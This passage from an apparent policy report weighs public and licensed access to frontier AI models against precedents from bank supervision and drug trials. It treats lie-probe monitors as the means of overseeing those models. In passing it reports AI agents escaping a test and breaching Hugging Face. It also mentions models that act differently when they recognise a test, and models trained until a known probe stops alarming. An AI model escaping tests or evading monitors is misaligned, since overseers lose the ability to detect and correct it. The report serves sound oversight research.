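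California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents but doesn't require audits. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't have to be reported under the law. The law's definition of an incident mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agents had escaped from a test.

New York's legislature originally included an audit requirement in its RAISE Act. The requirement was dropped after months of negotiations in which the industry had a strong influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

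A bipartisan federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, is one place where independent audits are under consideration, according to DLA Piper. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily accepted outside evaluation under a White House accord.

| Law or code | Who would look inside | Does it reach weights or activations? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Weights by name, activations by implication | In force, with only information requests publicly reported |
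| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators the developer chooses | Activations and gradients by name, "as appropriate" | Voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Only if "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Signed, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | No required auditor | No | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act | No required auditor | No | Enacted without its audit requirement |

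### Government institutes without legal powers

Some governments have built technical skill without a legal right of access. The UK AI Security Institute's published work on lie probes, vLLM-Lens and auditing games shows that a government body can do demanding technical work on model internals, although it uses open-weight models.

For closed models, the institute depends on the developers' cooperation. Charnock and colleagues report that it had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as did Apollo Research, so being part of a government didn't get it more time. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

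The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST, which writes voluntary standards and doesn't regulate companies. NIST's work with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets could help a future regulator specify how companies should provide access, but it doesn't give the Center a right to demand that access.

The EU has the strongest legal powers but a small team. The British institute has published more of the relevant technical work, but it needs permission to get access. If the two cooperated, the Commission might be able to demand access that it currently lacks the staff to use.

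### The case for access by a public body

The main argument for giving a public body access is that the developer can't set the terms. This mattered in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Goyal and colleagues report that OpenAI and the three investigators had agreed on seven questions in advance, and that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved. Under Article 92, the Commission could demand the model itself and write its own questions.

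Companies that refuse access can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. They can be fined for blocking an evaluation even if the model turns out to be safe.

A fairly small chance of a fine could change a developer's decision. In an invented example, a company with a turnover of €10 billion expects outside access to bring €3 million a year in benefits and €10 million in costs. It would normally refuse access, but it could then be fined up to €300 million. If refusing carried a one in 40 chance of the full fine, the expected penalty would be €7.5 million, more than the €7 million net cost of granting access.

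A public body doesn't need the developer's money or goodwill, and the developer can't dismiss it. Officials can also hold security clearances, which would let them test a model with classified information, for example about weapons. A private evaluator would need a government's permission to do that.

Perhaps the most important advantage is the power to act. A private evaluator that finds a deceptive model can only report it, while the Commission can order the company to reduce the risk. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before finishing its investigation, if there is initial evidence that the company has broken the Act.

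In a hypothetical case, a monitor is worth €30 million a year when someone acts in time on half of its real alarms. If a regulator raised that share to 90%, the monitor would be worth €54 million a year.

### The case against

A legal right to activations is useless without people who can interpret them. Developers compete for the same specialists and can usually pay them more. A regulator without this expertise might miss a problem, or accept a reassuring reading that a specialist would question. Its mistaken approval could do harm, because the public would trust it more than a company's own assurance.

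A regulator with access to weights would also still have to decide what result to require. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that companies still decide much of what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public list of such choices that would leave companies free to make them. For an internal-state monitor, the list might include the alarm threshold, the kinds of lies in the training data and the number of alarms that staff investigate.

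Like a private evaluator with several clients, a government body with access to every developer's models would be an obvious target for spies. A breach would be worse if the body held copies of the weights. The Commission can ask for the weights or for access through the company's infrastructure, where its experts could run a probe without taking a copy. A government that only used the company's infrastructure would have much less to steal, though it would still need to protect its reports and login details.

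Officials could also misuse their access. A government might threaten an evaluation because it disliked a model's political answers, or use what it learned about a model's abilities for military purposes. If a state ran a monitor continuously on live traffic, it would have to read its citizens' private messages to a chatbot to judge the alarms. The requirement to state a purpose offers some protection, because a company could challenge an improper request in court. Limiting officials to test conversations would offer more protection, but then they couldn't see how the model behaves in real use.

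The hardest objection to answer is that other governments could demand the same access. The EU's claim rests on companies offering their models in its market, and many other countries have valuable markets too. A US developer might accept an inspection by the Commission but not by a government it regards as hostile.

Even friendly governments add up. Suppose each government with access adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a leak that would cost €10 billion. One government creates an expected loss of about €20 million a year. If ten governments have access and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

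1 − (1 − 0.002)^10 ≈ 2%

which means an expected loss of about €200 million. The benefit would grow much more slowly, since all ten would largely be looking for the same hidden problems in the same model. Governments could avoid most of this duplication by accepting one another's evaluations, but they would first have to agree on whom to trust.

### Licensing private evaluators

A regulator could also set the terms of access and license private evaluators to run the monitors. The developer would keep the weights, and the regulator would receive the results and respond to them. The regulator would need fewer specialists than if it built every probe itself, but still enough to tell a good evaluator from a bad one.

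The EU and Illinois have each adopted part of this model. The Commission can create a standing list of experts after a public call and choose from it for each evaluation. These experts work on the Commission's behalf, so they can use its legal powers. The developer can object to an appointment but can't veto it. Illinois requires a private audit every year, a regularity the EU system lacks, but the developer chooses the auditor and can pick a different one the next year.

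Independence rules could exclude the people with the most experience. Before it appoints an expert, the Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, including developers that aren't under evaluation. All four of OpenAI's embedded assessors have such ties, though the Commission can still appoint them. Banning everyone with these ties would leave very few qualified candidates, but a lenient approach would let evaluators judge companies whose cooperation they need for their other work.

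Applicants for a licence should also have to show that they can find hidden problems. Auditing games, in which teams search models for planted flaws, could test this. Suppose a team must find at least eight of ten flaws to pass. A team with an 80% chance of finding each flaw would pass about 68% of the time, and a team with a 50% chance would pass about 5% of the time. Testing on more models would distinguish the two teams more reliably. The regulator would have to keep changing the flaws so that candidates couldn't prepare for particular ones.

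The licence could set terms that developers and evaluators now negotiate case by case. It could guarantee the evaluator activations from the layers it chooses, prohibit the developer from training against the evaluator's probe, and require the evaluator to send its full findings to the regulator. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend taking particularly serious or unresolved concerns to a government body when other mechanisms have failed to address them. The licence could make this a duty, so that an evaluator wouldn't have to choose between reporting a problem and keeping its access.

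If developers paid a levy to the regulator, and the regulator chose and paid the evaluators, a developer couldn't reward a lenient evaluator with more work. But evaluators might then become reluctant to criticise the regulator, for example by reporting that it had ignored an alarm. Publishing their reports, with redactions that the regulator has to justify, would let outsiders notice if that happened.

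Hungary has proposed something closer to direct supervision, with EU safety teams working inside frontier labs. Officials would learn a company's systems over months, as METR's researchers are doing at Anthropic, instead of starting over with each request. The teams would need enough specialists to staff them and enough independence from the labs to remain critical of them.

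## What does bank supervision show about outsiders with deep access?

Officials have examined banks from the inside for about two centuries, leaving a record of what outsiders with deep access achieve and how they fail. US states began in the early 1800s, and the federal government followed in 1863 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters and oversees national banks. Anthropic has compared METR's position to that of bank examiners, and Hungary has proposed a similar arrangement, with EU teams inside AI labs.

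### What examiners can see and do

A US statute, 12 U.S.C. § 481, lets an examiner look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. The examiner doesn't need to suspect wrongdoing first. Charnock and colleagues cite the statute as a precedent for evaluators who work inside AI companies.

Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Comptroller, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. They assign teams to the largest banks, with each team following a single bank. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people on each of the eight most important banks, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The teams mostly read their bank's regular reports, some of which are daily, and also meet its directors and specialists. The Comptroller tends to station staff permanently at the banks,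 while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices.

The agencies can also act on what they find. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo 2026), by a law professor and former Fed governor, describes how these powers developed. At first the Comptroller could close a bank that broke the rules but could do little else. Closing one over a modest breach would have cut off credit to local businesses, so the office sometimes let violations pass. Congress later added milder remedies. Since 1966 the agencies have been able to remove bank officials and order banks to stop unsafe practices, and since 1978 they have been able to impose fines. They also rate each bank from 1 to 5, usually every year, and a poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums.

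If a regulator could respond to a deceptive AI model only by banning it, it might hesitate, as the early Comptrollers did. It would probably be more willing to order a new test with an outsider's probe, or to restrict the model to certain uses, if it had those powers.

Banks share so much with supervisory agencies partly because the agencies keep it secret. Examination reports and ratings legally belong to the agency, and even the bank can't publish its own. An examiner who reveals a borrower's name without permission commits a crime. The public learns less about a bank's examination than about METR's work at Anthropic, even though METR's published account was redacted. But a bank's supervisor can also act on what it learns. An AI evaluator who has to withhold the evidence and can't order changes protects the public through neither disclosure nor enforcement.

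Secrecy also hides supervisors' own mistakes. Tarullo notes that outsiders usually see how an agency supervised a bank only after the bank has failed. Since 1991, an agency's inspector general has had to investigate every failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. An AI law could similarly require a review, after any serious incident, of what the evaluators had seen and whom they had told.

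Another law, 12 U.S.C. § 1820(k), requires senior examiners to wait one year before becoming an employee, director or consultant of a bank they supervised. It covers examiners who were responsible for the bank for at least two of their last 12 months in government. Violators can be fined up to $250,000.

In its guide to on-site inspections, the European Central Bank expects euro-area banks to give inspectors a room they can lock and read-only access to their computer systems, so that inspectors can search records without altering them. A lie probe would fit this arrangement fairly well, because it reads a model's activations without changing them. Steering changes them, so it would need an exception or a separate copy of the model on the developer's machines.

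### What happened when the examiners left

Good evidence on the value of inspection comes from 1983, when the Federal Home Loan Bank for Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. The bank supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 employees in the bank's supervision department quit rather than move. The two remaining field agents had to cover almost 500 thrifts. Normal supervision didn't return for years, and in 1986 regulators in Washington sent in 250 people from other districts for six weeks of intensive examinations.

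Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used the move as a natural experiment. The authorities had chosen Dallas for its size and its airport, not because of any problem at the thrifts, and the thrifts in the study followed the same federal rules as those elsewhere. The two Fed economists measured *S*, the share of a thrift's assets in risky property investments, and compared how it changed in the two groups:

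effect = (*S*<sub>after</sub> − *S*<sub>before</sub>, in the district) − (*S*<sub>after</sub> − *S*<sub>before</sub>, elsewhere)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced thrifts across the country, such as interest rates. In an invented example where the share rose from 10% to 18% in the district and from 10% to 13% elsewhere, the effect would be 5 percentage points, which is also the largest effect the researchers found. The extra risk-taking stopped after the reinforcements arrived, but by then it had led to more and costlier failures.

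The subtraction can't remove influences specific to this district, such as the effect of falling oil prices on Texas property. The researchers therefore also looked at similar commercial banks, which had a different supervisor from the thrifts. The banks in the district showed no such pattern. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), adds that thrifts with less oversight grew faster and that the authorities took longer to close insolvent ones.

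The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from inspecting thrifts and how much from acting on the findings, because both declined after the move. Examiners in this system checked financial reports for technical compliance and couldn't demand corrections, while supervisors could judge the quality of a thrift's loans and press its directors to change course. For AI, the result therefore supports giving access to an outsider who can respond to what a monitor shows, and is weaker evidence for giving it to one who can only look.

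Thrifts also had unusually strong reasons to gamble, because they had little capital to lose and the government insured their depositors. AI developers have no insured deposits, but they too might pay for only part of the harm they cause.

Losing nearly all the supervisors is an extreme case. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) studied smaller differences in supervision. The largest banks in each Fed district receive extra attention from supervisors, so a bank can get more attention than a similar bank in a district with bigger banks. The study matched such banks and found that those with more supervision held safer loans and suffered less in industry downturns, but didn't grow more slowly or earn less.

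By contrast, Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, reports that earlier intervention at failing banks makes their failures cheaper but also reduces lending. Both findings may be right, since restraining a bank close to failure is different from watching a healthy one closely. Tarullo concludes that supervision has generally made banks safer, but notes that most of these studies come from researchers with ties to the agencies, who can see confidential ratings. Evidence about hidden test awareness in AI models has a similar weakness, because most of it comes from the developers.

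### Supervisors who saw problems and did too little

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 under the Fed's supervision. It had quadrupled in size within a few years. Ninety-four percent of its deposits were uninsured, about twice the industry's share, so customers could withdraw most of their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. It had no chief risk officer for most of its final year.

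Accounting rules let the bank ignore falling prices on bonds it planned to keep. At the end of 2022, it reported $15 billion in equity, the amount by which its assets exceeded its debts. At market prices, its equity was about −$3 billion. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

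According to Tarullo, the supervisors focused on the bank's process for managing withdrawals and paid too little attention to whether the bank could meet them. When the bank's own models gave worrying results, it changed the models' assumptions instead of its practices, and the supervisors failed to respond quickly or firmly. They had noticed many other problems. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Fed's April 2023 review.

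An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by checking that a developer has a written policy for its lie probe without testing the probe on new lies. A developer that raised its alarm threshold after a week of unwelcome alarms would be doing much what the bank did with its assumptions. To notice this, an evaluator would need a record of every past threshold and the reason for each change. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* proposes that AI supervisors start with the company's risk management process and run deeper tests when necessary. Silicon Valley Bank's failure is a good reason to run some of those tests from the start.

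The Swiss bank Credit Suisse collapsed the same month. Its regulator, FINMA, reported in December 2023 that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews there between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that required action. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that FINMA used many of its powers but never the strongest one. After the collapse, FINMA said it needed stronger tools. More access would probably have done little to save Credit Suisse, since the supervisors already had a long list of problems.

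Tarullo gives a political reason for such hesitation. In good times, most people want banks to lend, and few campaign for stricter supervision. When the agencies proposed guidance on commercial property lending in 2006, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many after large losses on such loans. An AI supervisor would face similar pressure if an alarm threatened to delay a popular model.

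One way to resist this pressure is to decide on the response in advance. After an earlier crisis, Congress required the banking agencies to take certain steps as a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. A licence for an AI developer could likewise require it to restrict a model whenever confirmed alarms passed an agreed rate. But an automatic rule can't help if the number that triggers it is wrong, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank, whose reported capital stayed well above the minimum.

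### Do examiners side with the banks?

Regulatory capture is the tendency of a regulator to favour the companies it oversees over the public. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, this may happen to bank examiners because they hope for a well-paid job at a bank, or because they gradually adopt its outlook through daily contact with its staff. The essay describes capture as one of the few regulatory problems that close supervision makes worse.

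Carmen Segarra, an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations while overseeing Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012, after seven months. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. In one, a superior called a Goldman deal "legal but shady", but the team was reluctant to press the bank about it. Segarra also said her superiors wanted her to drop a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed rejected her allegations, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. The recordings are evidence about one team and can't show how common such deference is.

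Agarwal and colleagues (2014) measured leniency more broadly. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered the ratings almost twice as often, and differences between the banks can't explain this because both groups examined the same ones. The banks also took corrective action after a stricter examiner arrived. The choice of examiner therefore affected both the ratings and how the banks behaved. This doesn't prove capture, since state agencies may have had fewer staff or cared more about local lending.

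An AI regulator could use the same method by having two evaluators take turns with one developer. If one evaluator kept finding fewer problems than the other, the regulator would have a reason to check that evaluator's skill and independence.

Keeping evaluators at a distance is probably a poor way to prevent capture. Kandrac and Schlusche cite research by Gopalan and colleagues (2016), who studied what happened when supervisors opened and closed field offices. Banks farther from their supervisor borrowed more relative to their capital and were more likely to fail. The information supervisors gained from being nearby seems to have outweighed any independence they lost.

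### The breach at the Comptroller's office

In February 2025, the Comptroller's office disclosed that intruders had broken into its email system. Bloomberg reported in April that the intruders had been reading the email of about 100 officials for roughly 20 months, starting in June 2023, and had gained access to some 150,000 messages. The office told Congress that the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. JPMorgan Chase and BNY responded by sharing less information with the office electronically.

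The breach therefore weakened supervision as well as secrecy. The office still had the legal right to see everything, but two of the country's most important banks no longer trusted it to keep their information safe. Any estimate of the harm from a leak in AI should include a similar loss of cooperation.

The intruders reached correspondence about the banks but not the banks' own systems. An evaluator's stolen emails could similarly reveal failed safety tests or how a monitor works, but they wouldn't let anyone run the model. But if a regulator kept copies of weights on a network that intruders could search for 20 months, the intruders could steal several generations of models from every developer it supervised.

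### What US regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

Supervision can also shrink without a change in the law. Anand and Nguyen reported for Reuters in 2025 that US regulators were pulling back on examinations, in some cases because layoffs and a hiring freeze had left them short of staff. *How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision*, a Reuters report published in the Miami Herald in May 2026, described the changes as the biggest overhaul of bank supervision since the 2008 financial crisis.

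US bank regulators have reduced the number and scope of examinations and proposed a new system of confidential ratings, according to The Daily Herald's *As Fed leashes bank examiners, Wall Street pushes for more wins*. The Fed has also limited the formal notices that require banks to fix problems. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, plans to cut regulation and supervision staff by about 30%. Orrick's *Prudential regulators outline oversight reforms in Senate banking committee hearing* (2026) reports that the FDIC is easing examinations for well-rated community banks and creating an independent appeals office. In October, Bowman announced that the Fed would reorganise supervision into five regions and raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*.

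The regulators argue that examiners had become too preoccupied with process. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports this argument, because its supervisors paid too much attention to process. But they also acted too slowly, and issuing fewer formal notices could make that worse. Seru (2026), in *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision*, warns that the changes could make it harder to spot emerging risks. The thrift experiment supports this concern, although a 30% cut is much smaller than the losses in Little Rock. It is too early to measure the effect of the changes on bank failures.

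Financial independence didn't prevent any of this. Tarullo notes that all three agencies fund themselves without annual budgets from Congress. Their own leaders made the cuts. A levy on AI developers could likewise protect a supervisor from a hostile legislature, but not from a leader who wanted less supervision.

Bowman's new director of supervision, Randall Guynn, is a former Wall Street lawyer. The one-year rule doesn't apply to appointments like this, because it restricts only examiners who leave for a bank. For AI auditors, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods in both directions.

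### How writers on AI use the precedent

Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as powers to gather information combined with wide discretion in using them. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* builds on that work and lists reasons to supervise AI developers like large banks. The developers are complex and change quickly, their failures could be very harmful, and they have strong incentives to get around fixed rules. There are also few enough at the frontier, three to six in the US by the essay's count, for a regulator to give each its own team.

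Kevin Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown apply the idea to AI in *Supervising Risk* (2026). Conti-Brown earlier wrote a history of US bank supervision with Sean Vanatta. Charnock and colleagues cite *Supervising Risk* and Wills's paper among those that argue for borrowing from industries with on-site reviews, but say these papers don't set out what such reviews should involve at an AI company.

Rosenbacke and colleagues object that Anthropic's plan leaves out three things that make bank supervision work. A bank can't stop paying its supervisor after a disagreement. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and both sides know the next step in advance. The supervisor can also freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator with a desk and the right to publish has none of these protections or powers. The record of bank supervision supports this criticism, though Credit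 Suisse shows that such powers aren't enough.

The proposed solution is to begin with a contract under which developers would pay into a common fund and an outsider could stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. Banks did something similar before the United States had a central bank. The New York clearing house, through which banks settled payments with one another, examined members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel those that failed.

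Expulsion was a serious threat because banks needed the clearing house to do business. AI developers don't depend on any comparable service run by their competitors, so a developer that disliked an order could more easily leave the agreement. Governments had similar leverage over banks, which needed a charter to operate and deposit insurance to attract customers. AI developers generally don't need a charter or licence, so a legislature would have to create that leverage.

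### Where the comparison breaks down

An examiner who copies a bank's loan records doesn't get the bank's money, its customers or the right to collect the loans. Someone who copies a model's weights has a working model, and the developer can't get that copy back. Recorded activations and monitor scores are closer to a bank's records. Banking is therefore a good precedent for letting an outsider run a probe on the developer's machines, but not for letting a government store the weights.

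Examiners can also usually follow a bank's reasoning. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, give the example of a traditional credit scorecard, which was a short list of factors that stayed the same and had a stated reason for each. A frontier model has billions of weights, no one can give a reason for most of them, and developers replace their models often. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a loan file doesn't change when an examiner opens it.

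Banks and their examiners share accounting rules, so they can at least agree on what a bank reported and whether it met the legal minimum. Internal-state monitors have no equivalent rules, so two evaluators could choose different layers, training examples and thresholds, reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and have no agreed way to decide who is right.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because bank supervisors can't measure what they most want to know either. Tarullo explains that nobody can observe a bank's risk of failure directly, so the rules rely on substitutes such as capital, and banks adapt to them. An early international rule required banks to hold capital against promises to lend only when those promises lasted more than a year. Many banks responded by offering promises that lasted just under a year, which were riskier than regulators had assumed. The public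 couldn't see this, but two supervisors at the New York Fed did. An AI developer could similarly train a model until a known probe stopped raising alarms, and it would probably take someone with inside access to notice.

But even an imperfect rule gives supervisors a starting point. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that the lack of an agreed measure of AI safety strengthens the case for flexible supervision, since nobody yet knows which fixed rules to write. That flexibility would also make a supervisor's decisions harder to defend. If a supervisor ordered a developer to withdraw a model because of a probe's score, the developer could reasonably ask why that probe and threshold should decide. If the supervisor did nothing and the model later caused harm, the public would have no standard for judging whether the supervisor had been careless.

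## What does drug regulation show about outsiders with deep access?

Drug trials start with an agreement on what would count as success, which bank supervision and AI evaluation mostly lack. A company planning a clinical trial writes a protocol that names the main outcome, such as deaths within a year, and the method of analysis. Companies treat the resulting data as confidential, but government reviewers receive individual patients' records, independent committees monitor the results of ongoing trials, and academic researchers can apply to re-analyse finished ones.

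### The regulator's copy of the data

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so it has little choice but to submit its trial results, usually with a record for each patient. FDA statisticians then repeat the important analyses themselves. Reviewers typically go back to the original protocol to check that the company didn't choose its hypothesis after seeing the results (Turner 2005, *Correction/Clarification about FDA Review Documents*).

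The FDA also inspects the hospitals and clinics that run trials. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015) reports that inspectors spend several days checking that patients gave consent and that doctors followed the protocol. They may also compare a doctor's notes with the data the company received. The FDA typically excludes a site's data if the site gets the worst of three grades. About 2% of 644 inspections in the 2013 fiscal year ended with that grade. An inspector of AI models could similarly rerun a random sample of test conversations and compare the activations with those the developer supplied.

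Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorisation can lose their jobs and go to prison. This helps explain why companies accept such deep access, though they would have to accept it anyway to sell their drugs.

European regulators have worked with less data. *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level* reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was still deciding on new drugs without electronic patient-level data when it drafted its transparency policy. The agency could have asked for these data, as its *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* confirms. That document describes a pilot of using them, which began in September 2022. In a survey, 83% of participants saw some benefit for assessing drugs, and 93% for planning inspections. These are volunteers' opinions after only five applications, so they are weak evidence that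 decisions improved.

The pilot also exposed a shortage of statistical programmers and other specialists. *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (Psarelli, 2025) reports that the pilot had covered ten applications by June 2025. A new EU law that could make such submissions routine wasn't due until 2028 or later. The EU's AI Office has a small staff and could also lack the specialists to analyse a model's weights.

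### What the journals left out

The best evidence for deep access comes from comparing regulators' files with medical journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), a study led by the psychiatrist Erick Turner, took FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each trial.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
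|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | N/A | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, but in the FDA's files, 38 of 74 (51%) were positive. The drugs' measured advantage over a placebo was 32% larger overall in the journals than in the full data, and 11% to 69% larger for individual drugs.

The FDA had seen the failed trials and still approved the drugs, since a drug can work even if some of its trials fail. Its access kept it from being misled, but doctors who relied on journals got an inflated picture of the drugs' benefits. Outside researchers could correct that picture only because the FDA releases its reviews, and those reviews can be incomplete. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, another study of antidepressants, reports that the FDA's released files lacked key results for nine trials, all of which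 had failed to show a significant benefit.

The files were valuable partly because they covered every trial the company had run to win approval. An AI evaluator who sees only the lie-probe results that a developer chose to keep could be misled as the journals' readers were. Registering every test before it is run would let the evaluator see which results were missing.

Reporting has improved since then. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) published an update under the same title, examining 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the update's count. They also exaggerated the newer drugs' effect half as much. Rules requiring companies to register trials and report results came into force between the two groups of drugs and may have helped, but the study is too small to show that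 they caused the change.

It can take a lot of work to get the full record of a drug's trials. Governments had stockpiled the influenza drug Tamiflu for a pandemic, partly in the hope that it would prevent serious complications. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, describe trying and failing to get the full trial reports from the manufacturer, Roche. In a German comparison cited in *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, such reports gave complete information on 90% of the items that assessors needed, compared with 46% for journal articles.

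The researchers eventually obtained 107 reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug from the EMA and the two manufacturers. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from about 7 days to 6.3. The drug had no significant effect on hospital admissions, and it caused nausea in about one extra patient in 28 and vomiting in one in 22. It's unclear from the trials whether Tamiflu prevented pneumonia, because none of them defined pneumonia.

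The full reports didn't end the argument over oseltamivir. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* notes that observational studies consistently suggest the drug reduces deaths among severely ill patients, and recommends it for people in hospital. Such studies can mislead because doctors choose who gets the drug, but trials in mostly healthy people also provide little evidence about deaths. But both sides could now examine the same evidence. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* later reanalyzed Roche's reports, taken from a public database. Nobody could check an AI evaluator's verdict this way if the developer had redacted the evidence.

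### Inspection findings that stayed in the files

Inspectors can find serious problems in a drug trial that the people relying on its results never hear about. Seife identified 57 published trials in which the FDA had found significant violations at one or more sites, including false information in 22 of them. Only three of the 78 journal articles from these trials mentioned the problems. For 59 of the articles, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication, so there was usually time to mention the violations.

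Seife's team collected documents covering about 600 trials but could identify only 101 of them, mostly because of redactions. The sample shows how rarely the FDA's findings reached the journals. It came from failed inspections, so it isn't evidence that violations are common.

One of the trials, RECORD 4, tested the blood thinner rivaroxaban. Eight of the 16 inspections of its sites ended in the worst grade, and the FDA judged the whole study unreliable. The article reporting its results mentions none of this. Seife adds in Slate (2015) that the FDA withheld information from its own expert advisers. In March 2009, it told them about significant issues at two RECORD 4 sites. It did not tell them about falsified data at a site in a related trial, although an internal memo had described the falsification three days earlier.

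The FDA told Seife that naming the trials could reveal confidential commercial information, and that in some cases publicity might lead patients to act unwisely. Seife replied that under US case law, embarrassment didn't count as commercial harm. His argument is weaker now, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that agencies can withhold such information without proof of substantial competitive harm.

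Europe has the same problem. Terré, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature*, studied drugs that EMA had refused or whose makers had withdrawn their applications. Only one of 61 articles about inspected trials mentioned the inspectors' findings. Inspections had cast doubt on the data in 26 of the articles, which had a median of 135 citations. None of the 26 mentioned the doubts or carried a later correction. Most of the 61 appeared before EMA's public report, so their authors couldn't always have known, but the journals could have added a note afterwards.

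In these cases the regulator's access probably helped keep weak drugs off the market, but the doubtful results kept circulating. An embedded AI evaluator's findings could likewise appear in a separate report while customers read the developer's own safety claims. To reduce this risk, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that developers publish a plan for acting on the recommendations they accept. A developer could also be required to cite the evaluator's findings wherever it repeats a claim they address.

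The FDA is now promising more openness in a plan it published in October, *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). The plan's priorities include releasing rejection letters and inspection records, according to Studna's *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (2026).

### Did disclosure harm the companies?

In November 2012, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) said it would publish the trial data behind approved drugs and that it didn't consider the data commercially confidential. Its plans then changed repeatedly, as *Barriers to and facilitators of interventions to counter publication bias* describes. By 2014 it was offering downloads for academic and other non-commercial research.

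Companies went to court to stop some releases. AbbVie and InterMune won temporary orders blocking release in 2013, and PTC Therapeutics later fought the release of a study report on its muscular dystrophy drug. The EU's highest court ruled against PTC in 2020, reasoning that a company can't treat a whole report as secret. The company has to point to specific passages and explain how releasing them would harm it.

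EMA made companies justify redactions passage by passage, and few redactions remained. In the first year of its publication policy, the agency removed commercial secrets from only about 0.01% of 1.3 million pages. Anthropic, by contrast, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

These figures show how little EMA accepted as secret, but there is little direct evidence of what happened to the companies afterwards. Any study of that would have to separate sales lost unfairly because a competitor copied a company's methods from sales lost because the full data showed doctors that a drug barely works. The second kind of loss is an intended result of disclosure. Disclosure can also help an honest company by letting outsiders confirm its results. According to *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, the few trials that outsiders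 managed to re-analyse mostly held up.

### Committees that watch a trial in progress

A data monitoring committee is a small group of doctors and statisticians, independent of the company, that reviews results during a trial. The committee knows or can find out which patients are getting the drug, which the company's staff normally don't know. A separate statistician prepares the committee's confidential reports. After each meeting, the committee recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial.

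The committee is the closest precedent for an outside body that reads a live internal-state monitor while the developer keeps the weights. It needs regular results that the sponsor can't filter and someone who has to respond to its advice, but it doesn't need to own the data or run the trial.

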